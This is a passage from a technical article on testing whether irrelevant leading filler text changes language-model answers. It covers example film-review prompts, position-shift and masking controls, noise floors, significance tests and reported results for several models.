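vorpel datch miruno skeb tallifor grune osk pelvandy
Review: The plot drags and nobody on screen seems awake.
Sentiment (positive or negative): negative
Review: A warm, funny film with a perfect last scene.
Sentiment (positive or negative): positive
Review: Slow to start, but I was glad I stayed.
Sentiment (positive or negative):

# EFQ
Review: The plot drags and nobody on screen seems awake.
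Sentiment (positive or negative): negative
Review: A warm, funny film with a perfect last scene.
Sentiment (positive or negative): positive
vorpel datch miruno skeb tallifor grune osk pelvandy
Review: Slow to start, but I was glad I stayed.
Sentiment (positive or negative):

# EQF
Review: The plot drags and nobody on screen seems awake.
Sentiment (positive or negative): negative
Review: A warm, funny film with a perfect last scene.
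Sentiment (positive or negative): positive
Review: Slow to start, but I was glad I stayed.
vorpel datch miruno skeb tallifor grune osk pelvandy
Sentiment (positive or negative):
```

The last line is the same in all seven prompts. It names the two labels, so even the prompts without examples specify the permitted answers. In QF and EQF, this line has to come after the filler. If the filler followed the word "Sentiment:", the first pseudo-word would take the position where the model is supposed to write the label.

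A full test repeats this set for many reviews, with each label correct for half of them, and for several fillers at each length.

### Comparing the conditions

Suppose a test produced these accuracies, which are invented: 70% for Q, 62% for FQ, 60% for QF, 95% for EQ, 90% for FEQ, 84% for EFQ and 88% for EQF. The main comparisons, in percentage points, are:

| Comparison | What it measures | Invented result |
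|---|---|---|
| FEQ − EQ | Effect of leading text when examples follow | 90 − 95 = −5 |
| FQ − Q | Effect of leading text before a bare question | 62 − 70 = −8 |
| FEQ − EFQ | Effect of putting the filler before the examples instead of after them | 90 − 84 = +6 |
| FEQ − EQF | Effect of putting the filler first instead of after the question | 90 − 88 = +2 |
| EQ − Q | Benefit of the examples without filler | 95 − 70 = +25 |
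| FEQ − FQ | Benefit of the examples with leading text | 90 − 62 = +28 |

Neither of the first two rows can show by itself whether examples change the effect of leading text. That takes a difference of differences:

interaction = (FEQ − EQ) − (FQ − Q) = −5 − (−8) = +3

The leading text lowered the score by three points less when examples followed it. Rearranging the terms gives (FEQ − FQ) − (EQ − Q) = 28 − 25 = 3, so equivalently, the examples raised the score by three points more when there was leading text. For filler between the examples and the question, the interaction is (84 − 95) − (62 − 70) = −3, so the filler lowered the score by three points more with examples than without.

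Even when the interaction is positive, whether the examples protect the model can depend on the scale. In the invented results, leading text raised the error rate from 5% to 10% with examples and from 30% to 38% without them. The examples made the increase smaller in percentage points (5 instead of 8) but larger in relative terms, since errors doubled instead of rising by about a quarter. The result depends on the scale here because accuracy on the two clean prompts is so different. The experimenter should choose a scale before seeing the results and report all four accuracies, so that readers can calculate the effect on the other scale.

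### Mistakes that spoil the test

Most of the mistakes add a second difference between the prompts:

- Changing the chat template. *Measured or Real?* (2026) presented the same two examples either inside the prompt or as earlier turns of a chat. In one set of results on ARC-Easy, a collection of school science questions, Llama-3.2-3B scored 78.2% with the first format and 89.5% with the second. In another set the scores were 36.6% and 89.5%. Falcon3-3B hardly changed, so a format that is harmless for one model may not be for the next.
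- Reshuffling or redrawing the examples between conditions. Several sets of examples are better than one, but each set must appear unchanged in every condition that has examples. Xu, Ye and Ren (2024), in *Stress-Testing Long-Context Language Models with Lifelong ICL and Task Haystack*, drew five sets per task and used the same five on both sides of their comparison.
- Adding text to the examples as well as around them. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a language model, compares a plain four-example prompt with one in which the examples have supporting documents and the test question has irrelevant ones. Scores fell by 30 to 40% before the developers trained the model on similar prompts, but the comparison cannot show how much of the loss came from the documents attached to the examples.
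- Using a single filler sample. One string of pseudo-words may happen to contain a fragment that favours a label. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang used ten samples, and each should appear in every position being compared.
- Keeping only the questions that the model answered correctly on the clean prompt. Chen and colleagues selected items in a similar way, which made sense because they wanted to know whether models could process many easy items at once. In a test of leading text, it hides every improvement and can create a loss out of random sampling. If a model has a 73% chance of answering a question correctly and the experimenter keeps the question after one correct answer, its expected score on the next run is still 73%, an apparent fall of 27 points that the filler did not cause.

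## Separating position and length from content

In the film-review prompt, the pseudo-words raise the position numbers, lengthen the prompt and introduce new words all at once. To find out which of these changed an answer, an experimenter has to make one change without the others. Researchers have tried renumbering the tokens without adding text, hiding the added text from attention while still counting its positions, and comparing texts of equal length. None of the experiments below put irrelevant text before in-context examples. Most used a question without examples, and several put the filler in the middle of the prompt, so their results only partly apply to leading text.

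### Renumbering the tokens

A position shift changes the least, because it only renumbers the tokens. For their 2022 results, Sinha and colleagues kept the opening marker at position 1 and put a second marker, of the kind that separates texts in training data, just before the sentence. This leaves a gap after the opening marker, as real leading text does, so a drop in performance could come from the gap as well as from the higher position numbers.

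The first test used 67,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured how often a model gave the grammatical sentence the lower perplexity. RoBERTa, which learns by filling in missing words, lost little accuracy when the sentences were shifted. GPT-2, BART and OPT (a family of open models from 2022) lost much more. GPT-2's perplexity was lowest with no shift for more than 70% of the sentences, whereas the lowest scores of a model unaffected by position would have been spread across all the shifts.

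The experiment closest to a few-shot prompt tested OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters on six tasks, including science questions, paraphrase detection and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Changing the starting position lowered accuracy by 2% to 40% with five in-context examples, and by more without examples. The examples therefore seem to have reduced the loss, although no text came before them. Larger models lost more accuracy than smaller ones. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models may need more training data to learn how words relate at every position.

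Accuracy did not always fall. At a shift of 300, OPT-30B had its best accuracy on the paraphrase task without examples, and OPT-13B had its best on the sentence-inference task with five examples. Some of these peaks may be due to chance. The inference task had only 277 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, and the highest of many noisy scores is likely to be inflated. Even so, the results were too uneven for one shift to represent the others.

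Further training did not remove the advantage of the usual starting position. Sinha and colleagues trained four families of models further on shifted sentences and tested them at the same shift, but average scores were still lower than when the models were trained and tested without a shift.

In a small demonstration in their code, GPT-2-medium continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but with "the" when the sentence is shifted by about ten positions. The shifted prompt also has two extra markers at the front, so the shift may not be the only cause. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) repeated the test on GPT-2 with this sentence and two others, and moderate shifts did not change the top prediction.

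### What a shift can test in current models

The method is of little use for studying most current models, because they use rotary embeddings, and a uniform shift in position leaves rotary attention scores unchanged. The move to rotary embeddings was already under way in 2022, when Sinha and colleagues listed learned position vectors for GPT-2, GPT-3 and OPT, but rotary embeddings for GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and PaLM.

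Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, shifted the position numbers of 33 public models. In 32-bit arithmetic, a shift of 256 positions lowered accuracy by up to 52 percentage points in models with absolute encodings, but changed it by at most 0.03 points in models with rotary embeddings or ALiBi, an encoding that lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. In four models with absolute encodings, the largest change in a first-layer attention score was between 42% and 119% of the largest score, compared with less than a hundred-billionth in four rotary models.

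Two implementation details can break this invariance. The first is rounding. *When Precision Meets Position* (2024) found that a uniform shift slightly changes attention in Llama-2-7B when the software uses bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with two to three significant digits. The discrepancy came mostly from the first token and grew with sequence length. This alone could flip the model's prediction when two labels are almost tied, so 32-bit arithmetic is safer for a position-shift test.

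The other is a way of stretching a model beyond its training length. Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, describes dynamic scaling, which changes the rotation speeds according to the length of the current prompt:

s = max(1, current length / training length)

In the common version of dynamic scaling, the fastest pair of dimensions keeps its speed and the slowest turns s times more slowly. If a model trained on 8,000 tokens receives 16,000, most of them leading text, s is 2 and the slowest pair turns at half its usual speed. The scores between the examples and the test question then change even though the distances between them stay the same. An experimenter can prevent this by keeping the whole prompt within the training length or by turning dynamic scaling off.

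Many recent models combine several position encodings. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) describes hybrid models, in which some layers attend only to nearby tokens, or use a less compute-intensive substitute for attention, and others attend to the whole prompt. In the whole-prompt layers, developers have moved from rotary embeddings to partial rotary embeddings and most recently to no explicit encoding. Sebastian Raschka's online catalogue, *LLM Architecture Gallery*, lists a Marin model from November 2026 in which 36 layers use a 2,048-token window with rotary embeddings on half of each head, and the other 12 attend to the whole prompt without a position encoding. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* also records layers without position encoding in Llama 4 Maverick, Kimi Linear and six Nemotron models.

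Layers without a positional encoding can still learn relative position from the local layers before them, according to theory and experiments in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*. This information comes from the tokens in the prompt, so inserting pseudo-words could affect it, but renumbering positions should not.

For rotary models and these hybrids, a uniform position shift mainly checks the software. Li warns that position numbers easily become misaligned when software pads prompts or reuses stored calculations, and a large change after a uniform shift would suggest such an error. In a rotary model, shifting everything except the opening marker is more informative because it changes the distance to a token that many heads attend to heavily. Neither test is possible through an ordinary commercial interface, which accepts text but not position numbers.

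### Hiding the filler

In October 2025, Du and colleagues argued that length alone reduces performance, using masked filler, which takes up positions but receives no attention. They put a problem's description first, then the filler, then the question. The four tasks were adding three of 50 listed variables, school mathematics, MMLU and writing short programs. Their main experiment instead used visible text from Paul Graham's essays as filler.

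To check that the model could still find the description, it was asked in a separate run to recite the description and the question word for word, and only exact copies counted. Llama-3.1-8B recited 97% of the MMLU problems correctly both with no filler and with 30,000 tokens of essays, yet its accuracy in answering MMLU questions fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. However, Mistral-7B's recitation score on MMLU fell by 28.9 points at the same length, and Llama's recitation score on adding variables fell by 17. Reciting a passage on request also doesn't prove that a model used it properly when answering.

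The abstract gives losses of 13.9% to 85% and mentions five models. Only Llama and Mistral, however, received the essays and the masked filler. At 30,000 tokens, the detailed results for these two models are as follows, in percentage points lost:

| Model and task | Essays in the middle | Spaces in the middle | Masked filler in the middle | Spaces before everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, adding variables | 85.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
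| Llama, mathematics | 12.3 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 7.1 |
| Llama, MMLU | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| Llama, programming | 47.6 | 31.7 | 50.0 | 18.3 |
| Mistral, adding variables | 66.0 | 28.0 | 34.0 | 17.0 |
| Mistral, mathematics | 34.2 | 30.0 | 15.1 | 7.9 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 20.3 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 10.1 |
| Mistral, programming | 34.8 | 11.0 | 7.9 | 9.8 |

Du and colleagues ran every experiment once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. Mistral's mathematics score without any filler ranges from 64.2% to 70.6% across the four conditions.

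The masked column is their main evidence for an effect of length without distraction. The model attends to the same description and question as in the clean prompt, only further apart, and still loses between 7.9 and 50 points. But Llama loses more with masked filler than with visible spaces on all four tasks, by more than 18 points in programming. If the number of positions were the only problem, hiding the spaces should not lower scores further, so the mask itself may be hurting performance.

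The other three models, GPT-4o, Claude-3.7-Sonnet and Gemini-2.0, received only spaces in the middle. GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores did not fall on the task of adding variables, and Gemini's mathematics score rose by 6.2 points with 30,000 spaces. Claude's MMLU score fell from 82.2% to 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from random guessing, which suggests a problem with the format of its answers as much as with its reasoning. Claude's figures for adding variables and for programming are also identical at every length, probably because of a copying error.

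### The same filler, hidden and visible

Liu tested the mask by comparing results with the filler masked and with the same filler left visible. In his November 2026 experiments, each prompt contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the code. The filler around the statement was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. The prompts had no in-context examples.

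At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered between 96% and 99% of the questions correctly when the filler was visible and between 48% and 54% when it was masked. Masking the random numbers lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving them visible did not lower it. Accuracy with masked filler fell as the gap grew, from 93% at 8,000 tokens to 73% at 24,000.

Liu attributes the effect to training, which never includes a long run of position numbers with no tokens attached. The distances were within the model's context window, so it did not need to extrapolate to longer ones. The effect varies by model. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, masking lowered the probability of the right code by only about 10% to 33%.

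In the replication of Du and colleagues, he implemented masking by deleting the filler and raising the later position numbers, after checking on a Llama model that this matched an ordinary attention mask. If 300 masked pseudo-words stood at the very start of the film-review prompt, the visible tokens would therefore be the clean prompt's 150, numbered 301 to 450. Every position would shift by the same amount, so a rotary model should return the clean prompt's logits. Masked filler in the middle of a prompt causes losses by separating parts that the model needs to combine, but leading text does not separate the examples from the test question.

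The table column with spaces before everything is the closest to a test of leading text. Both models lost between 7 and 20 points in that column, but whitespace may itself hurt performance.

Liu reproduced the masked losses on MMLU. With 30,000 masked tokens between the question and its answer options, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B lost between 11 and 18 points. At 4,096 tokens, spaces hurt Qwen2.5-1.5B far more than neutral text did, and masking the neutral text increased the drop it caused from 1.6 points to 5.2. He did not test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond that length, so length itself could still hurt performance on reasoning tasks.

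Competing statements lowered the probability of the right code more than masking did. In the median prompt at 32,000 tokens, neutral numbers left that probability almost unchanged from the short prompt. Masking the numbers reduced it to about 30% of its short-prompt value, and competing statements, some of which gave a second code for the same word, reduced it to about 1%.

Part of that loss comes from the task itself. If a prompt contains two codes for the river, nothing in it identifies the one the experimenter counts as correct, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. Liu measures loss as the natural logarithm of the factor by which the probability falls, so an even split between two codes would produce a loss of 0.69. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 1.37 with one conflicting code, so ambiguity explains only about half of its loss. The rest is consistent with competition for attention, but Liu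 measured attention without intervening on it.

These results come from small models and mostly from one synthetic task. The retrieval models had at most 3 billion parameters, and one, OLMo-2-1B, dropped to 91% accuracy with 2,048 tokens of neutral filler. Finding a four-digit number is also easier than inferring a task from examples. The comparison is strong evidence against using a masked prompt to measure the effect of length, but weaker evidence that length is harmless in general.

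### Longer items or more items

In a March 2026 study, Chen and colleagues asked models to classify many items and report a total, and found that performance collapsed as the number of items grew. Because more items also make the prompt longer, they tested the effect of length separately by attaching an irrelevant passage to every item. This hardly changed the success rates, which suggests that the collapse was caused by the number of items rather than the length of the prompt.

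They also compared sets of naturally long and short items. Across all their prompts, success had a rank correlation of −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with total length. When they held the number of items fixed, the correlation with length ranged from −0.05 to 0.12 and was never statistically significant. Most of the apparent effect of length came from longer prompts having more items to process.

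A similar confusion could arise in a few-shot test, because adding ten in-context examples makes the prompt longer and also gives the model ten more inputs and labels to consider. To study length, an experimenter should add filler and keep the number of examples fixed. The study does not show that leading text is harmless, because the passage was spread across the items and only exact totals counted as correct. A model could misclassify different items with and without the passage and still have the same success rate.

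### Random text of equal length

Researchers can also replace the examples themselves with other text of equal length. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, did this with random text to find out why examples help some models and not others. He had 12 open models sort Ukrainian news texts into seven topics, with and without examples. The prompts with examples were five to eight times longer, so he needed to know how much of the change inside a model came from the extra length.

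He recorded the model's internal vector at the position where it gives its answer, which he calls the hidden state, and compared it between prompts. The measure is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles:

shift from examples = 1 − cos(h(no examples), h(examples))

shift from random text = 1 − cos(h(no examples), h(random text))

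content delta = shift from examples − shift from random text

In Llama-3.3-70B, the examples shifted the hidden state by 0.319, and random text of the same length shifted it by 0.252, or 79% as much. The difference between the two, 0.067, is the content delta.

Ovcharov gives the share of the hidden-state shift due to length as 40 to 79% in one place and 14 to 79% in another. But his figures for the 12 models range from 11% in Qwen3-32B to 79% in Llama-3.3-70B, with a median of about 22%, and only three models are above 40%. In most of the models, the examples therefore moved the hidden state much further than random text did.

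Ovcharov reports that models with a larger content delta gained more from examples. On the news task, the rank correlation across ten models was 0.65 (p = 0.043), and it fell to 0.50 without Granite 8B. On a second task, predicting the outcomes of court cases, the correlation was 0.59 (p = 0.074). The total shift did not predict the benefit. One of his supporting claims is wrong. He says that the two models that did worse with examples on at least one task, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-14B, have the lowest content deltas among the transformers with usable scores, but Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-32B both have lower content deltas than Qwen3-14B.

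The subtraction has a more basic weakness, because cosine distance measures how far a vector has turned but not in which direction. If random text and the examples each turn the hidden state 30 degrees in opposite directions, both shifts are 0.13 and the content delta is zero, even though the resulting vectors are 60 degrees apart. Comparing the hidden states for random text and for examples directly would avoid this problem.

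Besides differing in meaning, random text has different word frequencies from the examples and no sentence structure, as Ovcharov acknowledges. The share he attributes to length is therefore the effect of a particular kind of text at a particular length. He proposes shuffled examples or examples with wrong labels as further controls.

The only causal test used a compressed version of Llama-3.3-70B. Ovcharov blocked attention from the final token to the examples in every layer, and accuracy rose from 55.9% (114 of 204 test questions) to 59.3% (121). Accuracy for prompts without examples was 58.3% (119). A gain of seven questions in one model is weak evidence that the examples were reducing accuracy. The block was also incomplete, because the words of the test question could still attend to the examples and pass information to the final token.

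The random-text prompt is the relevant part of this experiment for leading text, because it amounts to irrelevant text before a bare question. It moved the hidden state in all 12 models, by 0.007 to 0.252. Ovcharov reports no accuracy for these prompts, so it is unknown how many answers changed.

### Choosing a control for leading text

In the film-review prompt, each control supports a different and fairly narrow claim:

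| Comparison | Claim it can support | Claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt, with and without 300 added to every position number | Position numbers alone change answers | Added text is harmless, if nothing changes |
| The same, but with the opening marker kept at position 1 | Distance from the opening marker matters, in a rotary model | Pseudo-words have the same effect as an empty gap |
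| Masked filler between the examples and the test question, against no filler | An empty gap between them changes answers | Length alone changes answers |
| 300 visible pseudo-words, against 300 visible tokens of an essay, both in front | The wording matters at equal length | Length has no effect |
| 300 visible pseudo-words, against 3,000, both in front | A larger amount of this filler matters | Length matters whatever the filler |

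None of these comparisons adds length alone, because hidden tokens leave an unnatural gap and visible tokens always have some content. The best available evidence for an effect of length would be if performance fell further as more leading text was added, with several unrelated fillers, such as pseudo-words, neutral prose and random words, while the examples and the test question stayed fixed. A drop with only one filler would suggest that the filler was the cause rather than length. In a rotary model, an experimenter can usually stop testing position numbers after one run that shifts them all by the same amount in 32-bit arithmetic, and use the remaining runs to test visible text.

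## Measuring the shift against sampling noise

Suppose a model answers 500 questions once on a clean prompt and once with leading text, with these results:

| | Right with leading text | Wrong with leading text |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the clean prompt | 370 | 30 |
| Wrong on the clean prompt | 30 | 70 |

Accuracy is 80% both times, yet 60 outcomes (12%) have flipped. Half of those flips turned a right answer into a wrong one.

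The standard significance test for paired right-or-wrong results misses this. McNemar's test, which Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compare in several versions, uses the statistic

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

where b is the number of questions that went from right to wrong and c the number that went the other way. With 30 of each, the statistic is 0 and the p-value is 1. With 40 and 20 it is 6.7 and the p-value is about 0.01, although the same number of questions flipped. McNemar's test is suitable for detecting a change in average accuracy, but it responds only to the net change. Fagerland and colleagues recommend a variant called the mid-p test over the exact version, which is too cautious. In 88% of the 9,595 scenarios they examined, the exact test gave a false alarm less than 3% of the time, when the nominal rate was 5%.

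Counting the flips directly has the opposite weakness, because random sampling also produces flips. Suppose the model always answers 340 of the questions correctly, always gets 40 wrong, and has a 50% chance of answering each of the other 120 correctly. Two runs of the same clean prompt, with no leading text, would then produce the table above on average.

To distinguish a positional shift from sampling noise, an experimenter needs to know how often answers change when the same prompt is repeated. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) compares this rate with the rate of change in a related case, where the answer options of multiple-choice questions are reordered. gpt-6-luna was the only model for which reordering changed answers more often than repetition by an amount whose uncertainty interval excluded zero. Flip rates were also much lower where accuracy was higher, which makes it hard to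 compare the raw flip counts of a strong model and a weak one.

### The change on each question

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang measure the chance of a correct answer instead of a single outcome. Let s(i,0) be the chance that the model answers question i correctly on the clean prompt, and s(i,j) its chance with the j-th piece of filler in front. With M pieces of filler, the change on question i is

Δ(i) = [s(i,1) + … + s(i,M)] / M − s(i,0)

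Averaging Δ(i) over all N questions gives the ordinary change in accuracy. Instability, the average absolute change, ignores the direction:

instability = (|Δ(1)| + … + |Δ(N)|) / N

Worst-tail degradation is the average loss among the worst-affected questions, usually the worst 10%. The experimenter sorts the questions from the largest loss to the largest gain, takes the first m, where m is 10% of N rounded up, and calculates

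worst-tail degradation = −(sum of the m lowest values of Δ) / m

For example, suppose ten questions change by −0.60, −0.10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, +0.10, +0.20 and +0.40. The average change is zero, the instability is 0.14, and the worst-tail degradation is 0.60, because the worst 10% is a single question.

Δ(i) averages over the pieces of filler before instability takes the absolute value, so if one string of pseudo-words raises a question's chance by 0.5 and another lowers it by 0.5, the question counts as unchanged. Instability therefore measures the strings' shared effect and can miss effects that depend on the particular string. Calculating the absolute change for each string separately can reveal those effects, but it requires many more runs per string.

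### The noise floor

The true chances are unknown, so the experimenter estimates them by running each prompt several times. If the leading text has no effect, the two estimates for a question will still differ by chance. Positive and negative differences cancel in average accuracy but not in instability. With n runs in each condition and a true chance s in both, the average absolute difference is roughly

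√(2/π) × √(2s(1 − s)/n)

For a question that the model answers correctly half the time, 20 runs per condition give 0.798 × 0.158, or about 0.126. The exact value is 0.125. Without any true effect, then, such questions have an apparent instability of 12.5 percentage points. The exact calculation for other cases gives:

| Runs per condition | Question answered correctly 50% of the time | Question answered correctly 90% of the time |
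|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.125 | 0.073 |
| 80 | 0.063 | 0.038 |

The noise floor is the value a measure takes from random sampling alone. Halving it takes about four times as many runs per question, and adding questions does not lower it. Worst-tail degradation has a higher floor because it selects the questions with the worst results by chance. In a large set of questions that each have a 50% chance of being answered correctly, 20 runs per condition would produce a worst-tail degradation of about 27 points from noise alone.

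In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) separates two kinds of noise in an average score. Prediction noise comes from the model answering the same question differently on different runs, and data noise comes from which questions were drawn. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only prediction noise, but this can help a great deal because Wang found that prediction noise was usually the larger of the two for differences between models. On a programming test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that a difference between two typical models must reach 11 points to be significant with one run per question and no pairing, but only 2 to 4 points if the models are compared question by question and their scores are averaged over repeated runs.

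With an open model, the experimenter can avoid prediction noise by reading the probability of the correct label directly, so each version of the film-review prompt needs only one run. Wang calls greedy decoding and fixed random seeds brittle ways to remove this noise, because they work only on exactly the same model and lowering the temperature changes the expected score. Greedy decoding also turns a tiny shift between nearly tied labels into a complete flip.

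### Correcting for the floor

Commercial interfaces often don't provide these probabilities. For such models, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang estimated the noise floor from clean runs alone, by a method called the bootstrap. Their experiment had 20 clean runs per question and two runs with each of ten pieces of filler, so the procedure is:

1. For each question, take the 20 clean results and draw 20 at random, putting each one back before the next draw. These stand in for the clean condition.
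2. From the same 20 results, draw ten groups of two in the same way. These stand in for the ten filler conditions.
3. Calculate instability and worst-tail degradation across all the questions. Every result came from a clean prompt, so any apparent effect is noise.
4. Repeat 1,000 times and average the results to get the two noise floors.
5. Subtract the floors from the values measured with real filler.

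Correcting for sampling noise makes a large difference. On MMLU-Pro, gpt-5.5 had a raw instability of 4.6 points, and subtracting the noise floor of 2.2 leaves 2.4. The correction also lowers its worst-tail degradation from 20.6 to 10.0.

But subtracting the whole floor can remove too much. If filler lowers the chance of a correct answer to a question from 75% to 25%, sampling noise can make the loss look larger or smaller but will almost never turn it into a gain, so the average absolute change stays close to 50 points. The correction still subtracts the roughly 11 points that noise would produce on an unaffected question, leaving 39. This problem shows up in a published result for GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell by 2.1 points but its corrected instability was 1.2. The true average absolute change cannot be smaller than the size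 of the true average change, so at least one of these figures is inaccurate.

The bootstrap also makes a smaller error in the other direction. If the model's true chance of answering a question correctly is 95%, it answers correctly in all 20 clean runs 36% of the time, and the bootstrap then treats the question as having no noise.

The split-sample check measures the loss on the worst-affected questions without subtraction. For each question, the experimenter randomly divides the clean runs into two halves, does the same with the filler runs, and calculates the change from clean to filler separately for each half, giving d₁ and d₂. The experimenter then uses d₁ to select the worst-affected 10% of questions and d₂ to measure how much those questions lost. Bad luck in the first half can put a question in the worst 10%, but it doesn't carry over to the second half, so the expected loss is zero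 if the filler has no true effect. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang also swapped the roles of the halves and averaged the results over 200 random splits.

The split-sample estimate was higher than the bootstrap-corrected one in 31 of 32 combinations of model and benchmark. It was 12.0 rather than 10.0 for gpt-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, and 61.7 rather than 53.2 for Mistral-Large-3 on GPQA-Diamond. Splitting the runs makes it harder to identify the questions that lost the most, so even the split-sample estimates probably understate the loss in the true worst 10%. The 95% confidence interval was above zero in all 32 combinations, though only barely in some.

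The two halves also provide a measure that needs no correction. The noise in d₁ is independent of the noise in d₂, so the expected value of d₁ × d₂ is the square of the true change. Averaging this product over all questions estimates the mean squared change. The square root of that average is in the same units as instability, but it gives more weight to large changes.

To test whether in-context examples protect answers from the leading text, an experimenter needs a separate noise floor for each comparison. If examples raise a question's clean accuracy from 70% to 95%, the noise floor with 20 runs per condition falls from about 12 points to about 5. Raw instability would then fall even if the examples did nothing to counter the leading text.

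### Results for eight models

In their main experiment, published in July 2026, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang placed filler before 500 questions each from MMLU-Pro, SimpleQA Verified and Humanity's Last Exam, and 190 from GPQA-Diamond. The filler came from ten strings of pseudo-words, each 10,000 tokens long, and no in-context examples followed it. Each model answered every question 20 times with filler and 20 times without, at a temperature of 1, for a total of 67,600 answers and about 338 million tokens of filler per model. gpt-5.4-mini graded the answers. Six of the eight models ran without reasoning, while gpt-oss-120b and gemini-3.1-flash-lite, which always reason, used their lowest setting.

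Average accuracy changed by at most 2.1 points in 27 of the 32 combinations. The following table compares the steadiest model, gpt-5.5, with the two that had the highest instability, in percentage points and after the bootstrap correction:

| Model and benchmark | Clean accuracy | Change in accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
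| gpt-5.5, GPQA-Diamond | 63.8 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| gpt-5.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 12.9 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| gpt-5.5, SimpleQA | 50.0 | −0.9 | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Mistral-Large-3, MMLU-Pro | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| Mistral-Large-3, GPQA-Diamond | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Mistral-Large-3, Humanity's Last Exam | 5.1 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 12.2 |
| Mistral-Large-3, SimpleQA | 28.7 | −1.8 | 9.6 | 51.6 |
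| gemini-3.1-flash-lite, MMLU-Pro | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite, GPQA-Diamond | 57.2 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite, Humanity's Last Exam | 6.5 | +0.7 | 3.1 | 10.6 |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite, SimpleQA | 34.5 | −2.0 | 7.0 | 34.4 |

Mistral-Large-3's SimpleQA accuracy fell by 1.8 points, but its worst-affected tenth of questions lost about 52 points on average. On GPQA-Diamond, gemini-3.1-flash-lite had the highest instability of all, mostly because the pseudo-words made it more accurate. Instability alone cannot distinguish these two patterns. The clearest case of hidden change is gpt-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, where average accuracy did not change but worst-tail degradation was 19.7 points.

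The low figures for Humanity's Last Exam are weak evidence of robustness, because a model that answers 5.1% of questions correctly has little accuracy to lose. Even if it lost every correct answer, its worst-tail degradation could not exceed 51 points.

Some of the flips were on very easy questions. Without filler, gpt-5.4 correctly named Liverpool as the runner-up in its 2018–19 Champions League group, but with filler it named Napoli. Asked to compute 22 / 2 + 9 with filler, it answered 19 and did not correct itself. Without filler, it also began with 19, but then reached 20 in its explanation and switched to the right option.

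To classify the errors, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang gave gpt-5.5 pairs of right and wrong answers to questions on which gpt-5.4's accuracy had changed by more than 20 points. Calculation errors made up 62% of the new mistakes on MMLU-Pro, and false facts made up 96% of those on SimpleQA. On MMLU-Pro, answering a different problem from the one posed accounted for 21% of the errors corrected where filler helped and 6% of the new errors where it hurt.

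### Which questions change

The affected questions differed almost completely from one model to another. Across pairs of models, the average correlation between the changes on individual questions was 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. The lists of the 10% of MMLU-Pro questions that lost the most in each model also overlapped little. Shared questions made up 9% of two models' lists combined, compared with 5% expected by chance.

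Noise alone could produce a low correlation between models, so Zhang, Koyejo and Yang checked whether each model's changes were repeatable. They split the runs into random halves and correlated the changes between halves. The average correlation on MMLU-Pro was 0.73, so they calculated that a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still appear as at least 0.22. The changes are therefore mostly real but specific to the model. The check is weaker on Humanity's Last Exam, where the correlation between halves was only 0.23 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.26 for gpt-oss-120b.

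An evaluator therefore cannot use one model to list the fragile questions for another. Three models also rated the wording of each question for ambiguity, but their ratings had almost no correlation with the size or direction of the changes in gpt-5.4.

Uncertainty on the clean prompt predicted the size of the change somewhat better. It was measured as s(1 − s), where s is the fraction of correct answers, so it is highest when the model answers a question correctly half the time. Its correlation with the squared change was 0.66 when both came from the same runs, but only 0.21 when they came from separate runs. Most of the correlation in the shared runs was noise, since estimates vary most for uncertain questions. With this many runs, even a perfect relationship would have shown a correlation of only about 0.43, so 0.21 is a modest link. Uncertainty did not predict whether accuracy on a question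 would rise or fall.

Some correlation is expected, because the same shift in logits changes the chance of a correct answer most when that chance is near 50%. Measuring the changes in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) removes this effect, and the correlation was also 0.21 on that measure. Uncertain questions therefore seem to undergo somewhat larger shifts, as well as being more affected by a shift of a given size.

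### Filler, length, reasoning and training

The moderate correlations between the effects of different fillers need careful interpretation, because sampling noise can produce such correlations. If an experimenter compares each of two fillers with the same 20 clean runs, an unusually good set of clean results makes both fillers look harmful, so even two fillers with no effect would show a correlation of about 0.5. Separate clean runs for each filler prevent this. The experiments on open models avoid the problem because they read the answer's probability directly. In Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, with 1,000 tokens of filler, the average correlation between kinds of filler was 0.70, which is better evidence that they affect the same questions.

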